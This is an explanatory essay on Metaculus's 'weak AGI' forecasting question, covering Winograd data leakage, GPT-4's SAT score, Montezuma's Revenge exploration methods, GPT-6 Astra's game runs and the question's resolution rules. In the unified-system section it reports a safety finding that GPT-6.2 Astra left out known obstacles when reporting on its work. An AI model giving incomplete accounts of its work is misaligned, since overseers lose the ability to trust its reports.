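Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the apparent progress on Winograd schemas resulted from leaks, lenient scoring and leftover patterns in the data sets. When they corrected for all three, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis covered models specially trained for the task, such as RoBERTa. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3 and GPT-4, which learned mostly from general text.

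A wider doubt is whether the test measures common sense at all. In 2011, while Davis was assembling the collection, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned him in an email that clever engineers would find ways to solve the schemas "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Davis wrote with Leora Morgenstern and others, concedes that Hofstadter was right. Davis and Morgenstern, who had both helped to develop the challenge, had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people use it to do so. They now consider this a mistake.

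Their argument doesn't change whether a system has reached 90%, but it makes the result less interesting. Some researchers suggested as early as 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers, and the models of the early 2020s often couldn't even pick the right explanation from a list. Metaculus partly covers this gap by expecting a unified system to be able to explain its reasoning on a Winograd question, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the explanations.

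### The SAT score

The SAT mathematics section is scored from 200 to 800, and the 75th percentile in 2016 was 600. Metaculus compares the system with students from the same year as its exam, because the distribution of scores shifts a little over time. In the figures OpenAI used for its 2023 report, a score of 590 was at about the 70th percentile, so the 75th was still close to 600.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 590, 10 points below the pass mark. GPT-4 scored 700 in March 2023, which put it at about the 89th percentile and 100 points above the pass mark. It did not reach the pass mark on the other written test.

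OpenAI took the exam questions from official past papers or practice books. Before each question, it showed GPT-4 several solved problems from a similar exam, and GPT-4 then wrote an explanation and chose an answer. GPT-4 got 51 of the 58 questions right, which OpenAI converted to an SAT score of 710 using the chart from an official sample exam. The researchers then searched the training data for the questions, as they had for WinoGrande, and found four of them, all of which GPT-4 had answered correctly. It got 47 of the other 54 right, which implied a score of 700, and OpenAI reported this lower figure. In another comparison, GPT-4 got 53 of the 58 questions right before instruction training and 50 after it, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt.

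*GPT takes the SAT* (2024) tested GPT-4 on exams from different years, starting with 2008. The model scored higher on newer exams, and it answered a larger share of the questions correctly after the exam's format changed and the mathematics section grew from 54 to 58 questions. The study concludes that the exam had become easier. If so, the exams from about 2015 to 2020 that Metaculus specifies are among the easier ones for a machine. Another possible explanation is that newer exams and discussions of them are more common online and therefore in the training data. Either way, GPT-4's score on one exam is part of a trend across years.

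### Reading the exam from images

Metaculus requires the system to work from "just images of the exam pages", but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added an image only where a question included one, such as a diagram. The 700 therefore shows that GPT-4 could do the mathematics, but not that it could do so from images of the pages.

The difference appears to be small. In a second run, OpenAI replaced every image with a meaningless file name, and GPT-4 still scored 690, so the diagrams were worth only about ten points. GPT-4 would also have to read printed text and formulas correctly, and the report includes examples of it doing this. It summarises a research paper from pictures of the pages and solves a physics problem from an image of a French entrance exam. OpenAI chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how often the model misreads a formula. Still, GPT-4 would have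 to lose around 100 points to misreading before it failed.

*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 with better vision, got 25 and 22 questions right in two 27-question modules from an official practice test, or 87.04% overall. It concludes that GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4, for which it gives 87.50%. But that figure is GPT-4's score of 700 divided by the maximum of 800, not the share of questions it answered correctly. That share was 87.93%, or 87.04% without the four questions from its training data, so the models did about equally well. The practice test also has the two-module format of the newer digital SAT, not that of the exams from 2015 to 2020. GPT-4o's result supports the view that the mathematics is no longer an obstacle, but it isn't a pass on the page images of an exam from the right years.

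Strictly speaking, GPT-4 reached the required score in March 2023 but did not meet the format requirement. That requirement is unlikely to keep the question open for long, since current models routinely read documents from images and are much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was.

### The rule about SAT exams in the training data

The version of the question that Our World in Data copied in March 2023 allowed "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data". Other mathematics problems were "fair game" as long as they were arguably distinct from SAT exams. For example, OpenAI added problems from two public mathematics collections to GPT-4's training data, which would not have broken the rule. The rule was meant to ensure that the system had learned mathematics and not just the SAT.

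A copy of the question from February 2026 no longer has the rule, and the sentence that contained it now ends with the page images. Metaculus probably removed the rule after the middle of 2024. One participant in an online discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a widely read forecast of AGI in June 2024, still quoted it as part of the question to argue that the community prediction was too early.

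The most likely reason is that nobody outside a company could check whether a model complied. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where SAT papers and practice books are easy to find, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. OpenAI said it would give no details of how it had put together GPT-4's training data. Developers also had no reason to comply. In the comments on the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user assumed that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator had already decided to go by expert consensus instead of the strict criteria. This explanation is an inference from the problems that people raised, and Metaculus may have had other reasons.

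Removing the rule was a bigger change than renaming the question, because it made one of the four tests easier. People who had forecast a late date because they assumed no large model could comply were now forecasting a slightly different event. But keeping a rule that nobody could verify might have left the question open indefinitely, or left the decision to a panel's guesses. Most forecasters had probably paid the rule little attention.

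Under the old text, GPT-4 could not be confirmed as passing the SAT test and probably failed it. OpenAI's search of the training data found four questions from a single exam. That doesn't prove the data contained ten whole exams, but it would be surprising if a model trained on so much of the internet had seen fewer. The same applies to practically every large language model since. Under the new text, GPT-4 falls short only because it hasn't been tested on page images, and a newer model only needs somebody to run that test and publish the result.

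The risk that the rule addressed remains. A search for identical strings misses reworded questions, and SAT questions are so similar from year to year that a model can learn the usual types from old papers. Students prepare the same way, although few work through ten full exams. But GPT-4's score fell by only ten points when OpenAI left out the matching questions it had found, and the model had scored 100 points above the 2016 mark.

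## The Montezuma's Revenge criterion

The last of the four tests requires a system to explore the 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, within 100 hours of play. More than a year before Aguirre wrote the question, researchers had a program that could reach nearly all of the rooms, but it had trained for thousands of hours and could only play games. Language models could hold a conversation and do mathematics, but for years they were bad at steering a character around a screen.

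### The game

The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an Aztec temple in search of treasure. According to TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, Joe can jump and climb ladders but can barely fight, so he has to avoid skulls, spiders and fire. A single touch kills him. Some of the chains he climbs disappear and reappear. He needs keys to open doors, and amulets protect him briefly. Each room fills the screen, so a new player doesn't know what is behind the next doorway.

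Each level ends in a treasure room in the bottom left corner of the temple. Joe has a few seconds to collect treasure there before he falls through the floor into the next level. The Atari 2600 version has three levels, and the 24 rooms in the criterion are those of the first level.

A player can finish a level without visiting every room, so a recording of someone beating a level doesn't prove that they explored all 24. *Submission #6398*, by Lobsterzelda, describes a "tool-assisted" run, in which a person works out every button press in advance using an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The run beats all three levels in about three minutes. If it went through 24 rooms in each level, Joe would have about two and a half seconds per room, which is too short to cross most of them.

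The game awards points only when Joe does something significant, such as picking up an object or opening a door. In the first room, the nearest reward is a key. To get it, Joe has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, leap over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder, all without scoring. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

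### Why learning by trial and error failed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and gradually does more of whatever led to a reward. Most agents explore by occasionally pressing random buttons. This works in games like Space Invaders, where almost any shot may hit something.

Random exploration doesn't work in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the first key takes 12 correct decisions in a row. An agent that picks each time from six moves at random has a $(1/6)^{12}$ chance of success, or about one in two billion. If it never gets the key, it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from.

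In 2013, the AI company DeepMind built a system that outplayed skilled humans at many Atari games. It scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, according to Aeon's *Teaching an AI to beat video games still takes human imagination*. In 2016, most published agents still averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the game's rooms.

### Rewarding the agent for finding something new

The breakthrough came from giving the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places. If $e_t$ is the number of points the game awards at time $t$, the agent tries to maximise

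$$r_t = e_t + i_t,$$

where $i_t$ is an exploration bonus that is large for new situations and small for familiar ones. The simplest way to calculate it is to count how often the agent has been in the same situation. If it has been there $n$ times, the bonus could be $1/\sqrt{n}$. But in a video game the exact same screen hardly ever appears twice, because a skull may be a few pixels further to the left. Nearly every screen would then count as new.

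Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with what they called a pseudo-count. They used a statistical model that estimates how likely a screen is, given all the screens the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be that probability, and $\rho'$ the probability after the model has seen the screen one more time. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat{N}$ appearances of the screen among $\hat{n}$ in total, the two would be

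$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}.$$

Solving these equations gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For example, if seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 2% to 2.97%, its pseudo-count is 2. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact screen.

Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the bonus to $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$. The agent earns 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. It learned to move reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames (single images of the game). One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than any earlier agent.

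*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a different way to count visits. Each time the agent visits a situation, a virtual coin worth +1 or −1 is tossed, and a neural network is trained to predict the average result. After $n$ visits, the square of the average is expected to be $1/n$, so an average near zero suggests a familiar situation. The experiments also varied the chance of "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous button press instead of carrying out the new one. This chance is usually set to 25%. Sticky actions prevent an agent from succeeding just by memorising one exact sequence of moves.

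### Random Network Distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an OpenAI method that calculates the bonus with two neural networks instead of by counting. The target network has random settings that never change. It converts each screen into a list of numbers that has no meaning but is always the same for the same screen. The predictor network is trained to produce the same list for screens that the agent has visited. Its error, which is small for familiar screens and large for new ones, is the bonus.

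Earlier researchers had also used prediction errors as a bonus, but they usually asked the network to predict what would happen next in the game. This causes the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent in front of a television showing random static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus and stays there. Random Network Distillation avoids this because the correct answer depends only on the current screen and involves no chance.

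Burda and colleagues also let the exploration bonus continue after a "game over". They explain this with a player called Alice, who wants to try a difficult jump because she thinks there is a secret room on the other side. If she ignored everything after a game over, she would be too cautious to try it, but if she fails, she only loses the time it takes to get back to the same place. They still stop counting the game's own points at a game over, since an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

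One run found 21 rooms using the bonus alone. With the game score added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the method sometimes found all 24. The method had no human demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal data, so it came closer to meeting the criterion as written than any earlier method.

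In the experiment without the score, Burda and colleagues counted the rooms the agent found over the whole training run. Metaculus doesn't specify whether a system has to visit all the rooms in one game or can add up the rooms from many games. The wording "explore all 24 rooms based on the equivalent of less than 100 hours" seems to allow adding them up, since it refers to a total amount of play. This reading makes the criterion easier, because a system that keeps dying in one wing of the temple can explore the other wing in its next game.

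### Demonstrations, saved positions and Agent57

Other researchers got higher scores by giving the agent more help. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* distinguishes exploration, finding a sequence of actions that leads to a reward, from learning, remembering that sequence and adapting it to slightly different situations. OpenAI largely avoided the exploration problem by starting the agent's games from positions in a recording of a human player. The agent began near the end of the recording and moved to an earlier position once it could match the human's score from there. It reached 74,500 points, far more than Random Network Distillation later did without a demonstration.

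In November 2018, Stanley and Clune announced Go-Explore, a method that their team at Uber had developed, in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They reported that the best previous algorithm, most likely Random Network Distillation, had an average score of 11,347 and a maximum of 17,500, and had solved the first level at one point in one of ten attempts. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000.

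It works in two phases. In the first, the program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens that look alike when shrunk to a tiny image as one situation. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it, takes random actions from there and adds any new situations it finds. The idea is to return to a promising place before exploring, because an agent that explores on the way often dies before it gets there. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes from the archive while the game adds some randomness, so that the network can still succeed when things don't go exactly as before.

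In its first phase, Go-Explore returned to a situation by loading a saved position in the emulator, which skips the skulls and jumps on the way. A person at an Atari console can't do this because the console can't save a game, so this phase breaks the "standard controls" condition. The team later built a version that learned to get back by playing, so the idea doesn't depend on saved positions, although their best-known result used them.

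In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored a typical human on all 57 games in the benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, according to *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. Agent57 gets one bonus for reaching situations that are new to it and another for situations that are new in the current game, so it is rewarded again for reaching a familiar room after each restart. It also learns a range of playing styles, from very curious to focused on points, and a separate part of the program chooses which one to use. But it could play only one game well at a time, which the magazine calls its remaining disadvantage against humans.

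Some people took this as the end of Atari as a challenge. On 1 April 2020, AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020) discussed whether it fulfilled a milestone from a survey of AI researchers, outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Unlike Aguirre's criterion, which he had written less than three months earlier, that milestone puts no limit on practice.

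### Converting frames into hours

An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, so an hour of play is

$$60 \times 3{,}600 = 216{,}000 \text{ frames},$$

and 100 hours are 21.6 million frames. This makes it possible to compare the criterion with published results, because researchers normally report how many frames an agent has played. An emulator runs much faster than the original console, so the hours are not how long the training took. They are how long a person would need to play the same amount.

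Two easy mistakes in this conversion are to overlook parallel copies of the game and to count decisions as frames. Most experiments in the Random Network Distillation paper ran 128 copies at once, with 30,000 rounds of 128 decisions in each copy, or about 492 million decisions in total. The paper gives the total as 1.97 billion frames, four times as many, because the agent holds the button for four frames after each decision. Counting decisions as frames would therefore give a quarter of the real playing time.

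Metaculus's phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours is best read as the total play that the system learned from. The agent learned from all 128 copies together, so the number to compare with 100 is its total of 1.97 billion frames, or about 9,100 hours. The other mistake is to count each copy separately, which gives 71 hours and puts the agent under the limit.

| Method | Frames played | Hours of play | Result | Other condition it breaks |
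|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 50 million | 231 | 15 rooms | Built only for games |
| Coin flips (2023) | 100 million | 463 | Measured by score, not rooms | Built only for games |
| Random Network Distillation (2018) | 1.97 billion | 9,100 | Often 22 rooms, sometimes 24 | Built only for games |
| Go-Explore (2018) | More than 1 billion | More than 4,600 | Average above 43,000 points | Saved positions; built only for games |
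| Agent57 (2020) | Up to almost 80 billion | Up to 370,000 | Beat a typical human's score | Built only for games |
| Metaculus's limit | 21.6 million | 100 | 24 rooms | |

The figure for Agent57 is the one DeepMind later gave for beating the human score on every game. It therefore reflects the slowest game, and Agent57 may have needed much less for Montezuma's Revenge. The figure for Go-Explore covers only its first phase. OpenAI's agent, which isn't in the table, also required saved positions, and it learned from a demonstration that gave it a human's route through the game.

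None of these methods comes close to the criterion on both rooms seen and playing time. The pseudo-count agent used a little over twice the allowed time but saw only 15 rooms, and the agent that often saw 22 rooms used about 90 times the allowed time. Burda and colleagues compared training with different numbers of copies of the game, and even their smallest runs used half a billion frames, or 2,300 hours of play. The largest used 16 billion frames, or 74,000 hours, and had the best scores.

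Because an emulator takes little compute to run, researchers mostly competed for the highest score instead of trying to save time, and extra practice was the easiest way to raise the score. In 2022, another DeepMind team set out to reduce the practice needed and cut Agent57's requirement about 200-fold, but the slowest game still took roughly 400 million frames, or 1,850 hours.

Interest in the score also faded. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked what the record without domain knowledge would be on 14 February 2023. The community's median forecast was 1.08 million points. The question resolved at 43,791, which was almost certainly Go-Explore's average and was the lowest value on the question's scale. Most likely nobody had improved the record in the two years since the question opened. Forecasters had extrapolated from the rapid progress of 2018, but researchers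 had moved on to other problems.

Forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about the time limit as well. The 2017 Metaculus question *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* is probably the "closely-related question" that Aguirre linked in his criterion. It had 90 forecasters and closed in August 2018, and its latest estimate is June 2019. An even stricter version from 2021, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, allows less than 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. The median date from its 62 forecasters was 29 April 2026 at one point.

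Besides meeting the time limit, a unified system also has to pass the other three tests. The programs in the table learn only to press buttons. None of them could name an object such as the skull that kills the player's character, and Metaculus expects a unified system to be able to "verbally report its progress and identify objects during videogame play". A program that explored the rooms in 100 hours would have brought an AI company no closer to meeting the question as a whole unless the same system could also talk.

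### Operator and the imitation game

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a general-purpose AI agent that uses a web browser by looking at pictures of the screen, clicking and typing. koratkar (2025), who was writing about AI forecasting, spent several days testing it and claims in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* that it satisfied the Montezuma's Revenge criterion "per its original intention".

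Operator played a simple substitute for Montezuma's Revenge, which koratkar had asked another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write. The substitute was supposed to be as complex in the abstract as the first level of the original, and koratkar changed it so that Operator could recognise the objects. The player moves a black square past hazards, up a ladder and into a green "victory circle", and can use a "grapple" button to swing across a level.

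Operator worked out what the hazards and the ladder were, and it learned to use the grapple without help, although the instructions barely explained it. But it got stuck on the ladder because the square moved too slowly for Operator to see it rising. It asked for help three times, after working for seven minutes, then one minute, then another minute. koratkar told it that it couldn't grapple between levels, then that it had fallen off the ladder, and finally that it should keep pressing the up button even if nothing seemed to happen. Operator then finished the game in 32 seconds, for a total playing time of about ten minutes.

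Operator could use advice in plain English to change its strategy, which no agent in the table could do. It could also report on its progress, as the "unified" condition requires, but its reports were sometimes wrong. It once said that the square wasn't moving up when it was.

The test is weak evidence about the criterion, however. The imitation has neither 24 rooms nor skulls that the player has to jump over at the right moment, and a person gave the decisive hint. koratkar admits that the pictures and "motor complexity" of the real game seemed far beyond Operator's reach. Metaculus tests both by requiring a system to play from visual inputs with standard controls. The argument from "original intention" works only if Aguirre cared about the reasoning and not about the seeing and moving, but nothing in the question supports this.

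koratkar also considered the other three tests long since passed and described one as a two-hour Turing test. That is a condition of Metaculus's harder question about general AI, not of this one.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the investor Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, playing through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. The video is much better evidence than koratkar's test, since Astra played the real game and had to survive its traps. Astra is also a general-purpose model that can talk about its actions. But to count towards the criterion, a run also has to cover all 24 rooms, use only images and standard controls, and take less than 100 hours.

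The 24 rooms are in the first level, not level 3. A player normally reaches level 3 by finishing levels 1 and 2, so Astra very probably saw much of the first level. But Lobsterzelda's three-minute run shows that a player can skip many rooms on the way to the treasure, and a model that is trying to win has a good reason to do so. Only a list of the rooms Astra entered in the first level would show whether it visited all 24. An emulator can easily record one, because the game stores the current room's number in memory. Asking Astra to visit every room before going to the treasure would be even simpler.

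It is harder to tell from a video what help a model had. A language model can't connect directly to an Atari, so somebody has to write a program, usually called a harness, that sends it information from the game and turns its answers into button presses. Harnesses differ a lot in how much help they give. In the same month, an AI enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play through the puzzle game Portal. Astra received the position of the player's character as well as screenshots, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. CozyBlaze doesn't regard the run as a benchmark.

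A similar harness for Montezuma's Revenge would break the condition of "just visual inputs". It would also help significantly, because Operator's main problem was that it couldn't locate the square precisely. The run meets this condition if Krug's harness sent Astra only pictures, but not if it also sent Joe's coordinates or the room number from the emulator's memory.

Saved positions are another possible form of help. If a model can load an earlier position after each death, it can try a difficult jump fifty times, and an edited video will show only the attempt that worked. Lobsterzelda made the three-minute run with such tools. If Astra used them, it would be doing what Go-Explore did when it restored the emulator to an earlier state instead of walking back.

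The 100-hour limit is probably the easiest condition for Astra to meet. A language model doesn't need millions of frames to learn that a skull is dangerous, and a hundred half-hour games would take only 50 hours. All practice should count toward the limit, though, including games that somebody played with the model while developing the harness. Kenny, a blogger who had Astra play the dungeon game NetHack, reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) that it won only on its third attempt. A video of that attempt alone would leave out the first two.

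### Does pausing count as real-time play?

An Astra run of Montezuma's Revenge would almost certainly need the game paused while the model reasons, because the skulls keep moving and Astra can't produce an answer within a fraction of a second. In the Portal run, the game stayed paused while Astra reasoned and continued only while the harness carried out the moves. Without the pauses, the video is about two hours long. The whole run took 23 hours and 43 minutes, according to Hardwareluxx's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt*, a German report on the same run. Astra therefore spent about eleven hours thinking for every hour of play.

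One could object that freezing the game before every step isn't "real-time play" and makes the task much easier, since a person has to time the jump over the skull while it rolls towards them. The original console also has no pause button, so pausing is not one of the standard controls.

Metaculus's wording is "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play", and "equivalent" only makes sense if the system may play at another speed. Aguirre was writing about agents that ran through years of play in a few days, so he needed a unit that didn't depend on the computer's speed. If a thousand hours of accelerated play count as a thousand hours, then two hours of play with long pauses count as two. The emulator that researchers normally use also waits for the agent's next action before it shows the next frame. The only difference is that a small neural network answers within milliseconds,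 while Astra may take a minute.

Pausing also differs from loading a saved position. A pause gives the player time to think but no information about the game, and it doesn't undo a mistake such as jumping too late. The more reasonable interpretation is that pausing is allowed and only the time the game is running counts. In the Portal example, the choice of interpretation doesn't matter, because both two hours and 24 hours are below the limit.

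The pauses still limit what the result shows about Astra's abilities outside a game. A system that needs eleven hours of thought for an hour of action can't drive a car, for example, however well it reasons.

### Learning a game one has already read about

Montezuma's Revenge is more than 40 years old, and maps, walkthroughs and videos of it are easy to find online. Hundreds of research papers discuss its first room. Astra's training data most likely included much of this material, so the model may have learned where the keys were before it started playing. Metaculus requires the system to "be able to learn" the game, and a system already trained on the map seems to have less to learn.

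The same doubt applied to Portal. CozyBlaze had switched off Astra's web search for that run, but Hardwareluxx points out that this doesn't remove what the model had already learned about a well-documented game from 2007. In the NetHack run, Astra could consult outside material, including the game's source code.

OpenAI distinguishes between exploration and learning. In the experiment with a human demonstration, the agent didn't have to find the way, because somebody had shown it. A walkthrough in the training data has a similar effect for a language model, since it mentions the key in the first room and the treasure at the bottom left. Exploration, which reinforcement learning had failed to solve for years, is then hardly a problem, but the model still has to carry out the plan from pictures without dying.

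Models still find it difficult to act on what they know about a game. Kenny chose NetHack as a test because players who know the right move don't always manage to make it. A model may explain a monster perfectly and still forget all of it when the monster appears. In January 2026 he tried several models with a harness he had built and watched them struggle, although they had surely read a great deal about the game. Eight months later, Astra won with a harness it had written itself. Knowledge of the game can't have made the difference, since the earlier models had it too. But remembering the map gives a model a much greater advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, where the temple is always the same, than in NetHack, which creates a new dungeon for every game.

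The best language models can now learn at least simple games that they haven't read about. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an article about a paper by the New York University computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues, quotes their view that a language model will almost certainly fail at an unseen game. But Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games with no instructions, which were invented so that no model could have read about them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes on the objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code it invented. These games don't demand quick reactions, so the score is little evidence of whether Astra can jump over the skulls in Montezuma's Revenge. It does make it less likely that Astra depends entirely on a remembered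 map of the game.

It is also debatable whether relying on those notes is "learning". When an agent like Agent57 practises, the training changes its neural network, and it keeps the skill afterwards. A language model's network normally stays the same while it plays. It stores what it finds out in its notes and the text of the session, and if both are deleted, it has to start again. This can still be called learning, since a person who needs a notebook to remember the way through a maze has learned the way. The distinction probably doesn't matter for the criterion, because Metaculus requires only that the system explores the rooms within the time limit.

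Aguirre's wording gives some support to both sides. The phrase "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" directly follows "learn", so a strict reader can argue that everything the system knows about the game must come from the screen. Every large language model would fail by that standard, because all of them were trained on text about the game. The phrase can also be read as describing how the system must play, with no limit on the text it was trained on beforehand.

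The original SAT criterion supports the second, more lenient reading. Aguirre limited the number of SAT exams in the training data, so he had thought about systems that had seen the test before. He set no such limit on texts about the game, though he may not have considered it, since the agents of 2020 couldn't read. But Metaculus later dropped the SAT limit, so it would be odd to enforce an unwritten one for the game.

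A fairly cheap experiment could test whether Astra can learn the game and not just recall it. A programmer could rearrange the 24 rooms, move the keys and give Astra 100 hours in the new version, with pictures as its only information. Operator could not have read about koratkar's imitation, which was that version's one advantage over the real game. The original map is enough to meet Metaculus's wording, though.

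## Whether one system has met all four, and who decides

Even if GPT-6 Astra has explored all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, the same system must also pass the other three tests. The best-known results on the four tests come from different programs. Whether one system has passed all four therefore depends on what Metaculus counts as one system, what it accepts as proof, and who settles disputes.

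### The unified-system clause

Aguirre required "a single unified software system" to pass the tests. As examples of what he meant by "unified", he said the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or talk about its progress and name the objects it sees while playing the game. He wanted to rule out a program "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add a test of "introspection".

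In 2020, an engineer could have built such a program by combining RoBERTa for the pronouns, an Atari agent for the game, a chatbot for the conversation and a mathematics program for the SAT, with a switch to pass each task to the right one. The combination would have been no more general than its parts. The examples in the clause would rule it out, because neither RoBERTa nor the Atari agent could explain what it was doing.

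Given the remark about introspection, the explanations Metaculus asks for are best read as a sign that the system's parts are connected. An explanation may be clumsy or partly wrong without disqualifying the system. It probably doesn't have to describe accurately what went on inside the model either, since people are often wrong about how they reached an answer. This leniency matters for current models. According to an OpenAI safety report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released by November 2026, was more likely than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but a model with this fault is still one system.

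Aguirre wrote the clause before anyone had a general-purpose model that could see, talk and use a computer, so some cases from 2026 don't fit it neatly:

- **Different instructions for each test.** GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test only when it played a shy 19-year-old, and nobody would want that character to sit the SAT. But the model underneath is the same, just as an actor who does mathematics is one person. This should be allowed.
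- **Differently trained versions of one model.** A company could train one copy to imitate people and another to play Atari games. The two would share most of their training, but each would be specialised for one of the tests. This comes close to what Aguirre wanted to exclude.
- **A specialised program that the model writes itself.** Astra could probably write and train an Atari agent. That agent would do the playing, so the result would again be a sub-system for one task, and all its practice would count towards the 100 hours.

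The harness that connects a model to a game is the most difficult case, because it is software too. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the gap to memory, since the model was the same in both runs but the second harness let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. A harness that stores a model's notes or reasoning works for any task, so it seems compatible with the clause. One that contains a map of the temple or calculates the timing of a jump does part of this test for the model.

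A unified system isn't necessarily capable. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and move a robot arm. It fitted the clause better than anything before it, but its conversation was poor. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar guessed that a larger Gato could probably get through Montezuma's Revenge without special training, and so could a "frankensteined" version of Dreamer-v3, a DeepMind program that learns to predict the results of its actions. The patched-up Dreamer might pass the game test but fail the clause, unless its makers also taught it to talk.

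### What counts as proof

The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, or through a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that the system can meet the criteria. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

A demonstration can come from someone outside the company that made the system, such as Joey Krug, who posted the video of Astra playing. The rules also don't require all four tests to take place on one occasion. A university group could run the Turing test and a hobbyist could run the game, as long as both used the same model and published enough detail for others to check.

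The developers' statement is the easier route. It concerns what an existing system "is able to" do, so a company could in principle resolve the question with a press release and no new experiments. The safeguards are the words "confident" and "credible", which Metaculus doesn't define. "Confident" excludes a remark that a model could probably manage the four tests. "Credible" is harder to judge, because the developer gains from the publicity. A trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* similarly compared relying on industry experts to asking car salesmen how good the car is.

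Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, when OpenAI launched Astra, it listed the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on its website. The company also changed Astra's published hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means running a test repeatedly with slightly different settings to find the highest score. The changes don't prove them right, but they are a reason to ask how a company got its numbers.

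Repeated attempts would matter most for the Winograd test, where the pass mark is close to the highest score one can reasonably expect. Suppose a model gets 89% of WinoGrande questions right on average and takes the 1,267 validation questions, so that it needs 1,141 correct answers for 90%. Its expected result is about 1,128, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1267 \times 0.89 \times 0.11} \approx 11.$$

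By luck alone, it would pass about one time in eight. If its developers tried ten different prompts and the results were independent, the chance that at least one run passed would be

$$1 - (7/8)^{10} \approx 74\%.$$

A model tends to get the same questions wrong each time, so the runs would be far from independent and the true chance is lower. Still, a claim that a model "can score 90%" is much more informative if the company also reports how many times it tried.

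### The author's panel

The three-person vote gives the author a lot of power, since he has one vote and picks the people who have the other two. He loses only if both of his experts disagree with him. If each expert independently has probability $q$ of sharing his view, his view wins with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^2,$$

which is 75% even if the experts are as likely to disagree as to agree. The rule that he must choose them "in good faith" is meant to prevent him from picking two people whose opinion he already knows. Metaculus doesn't say what qualifies someone as an AI expert, who can call for a vote, how soon it has to take place or what happens if the author is unavailable.

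The panel could also overturn the administrators' reading of the Turing test, because under the question's rules the author and his experts settle disputes about a particular system. If they thought five minutes with undergraduates was enough, GPT-4.5 would pass that test. If they read the criterion more strictly than the administrators do, a model might need much more than an afternoon with four judges to pass. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the progress of AI and the opinions of the author and two experts whose identities they don't know.

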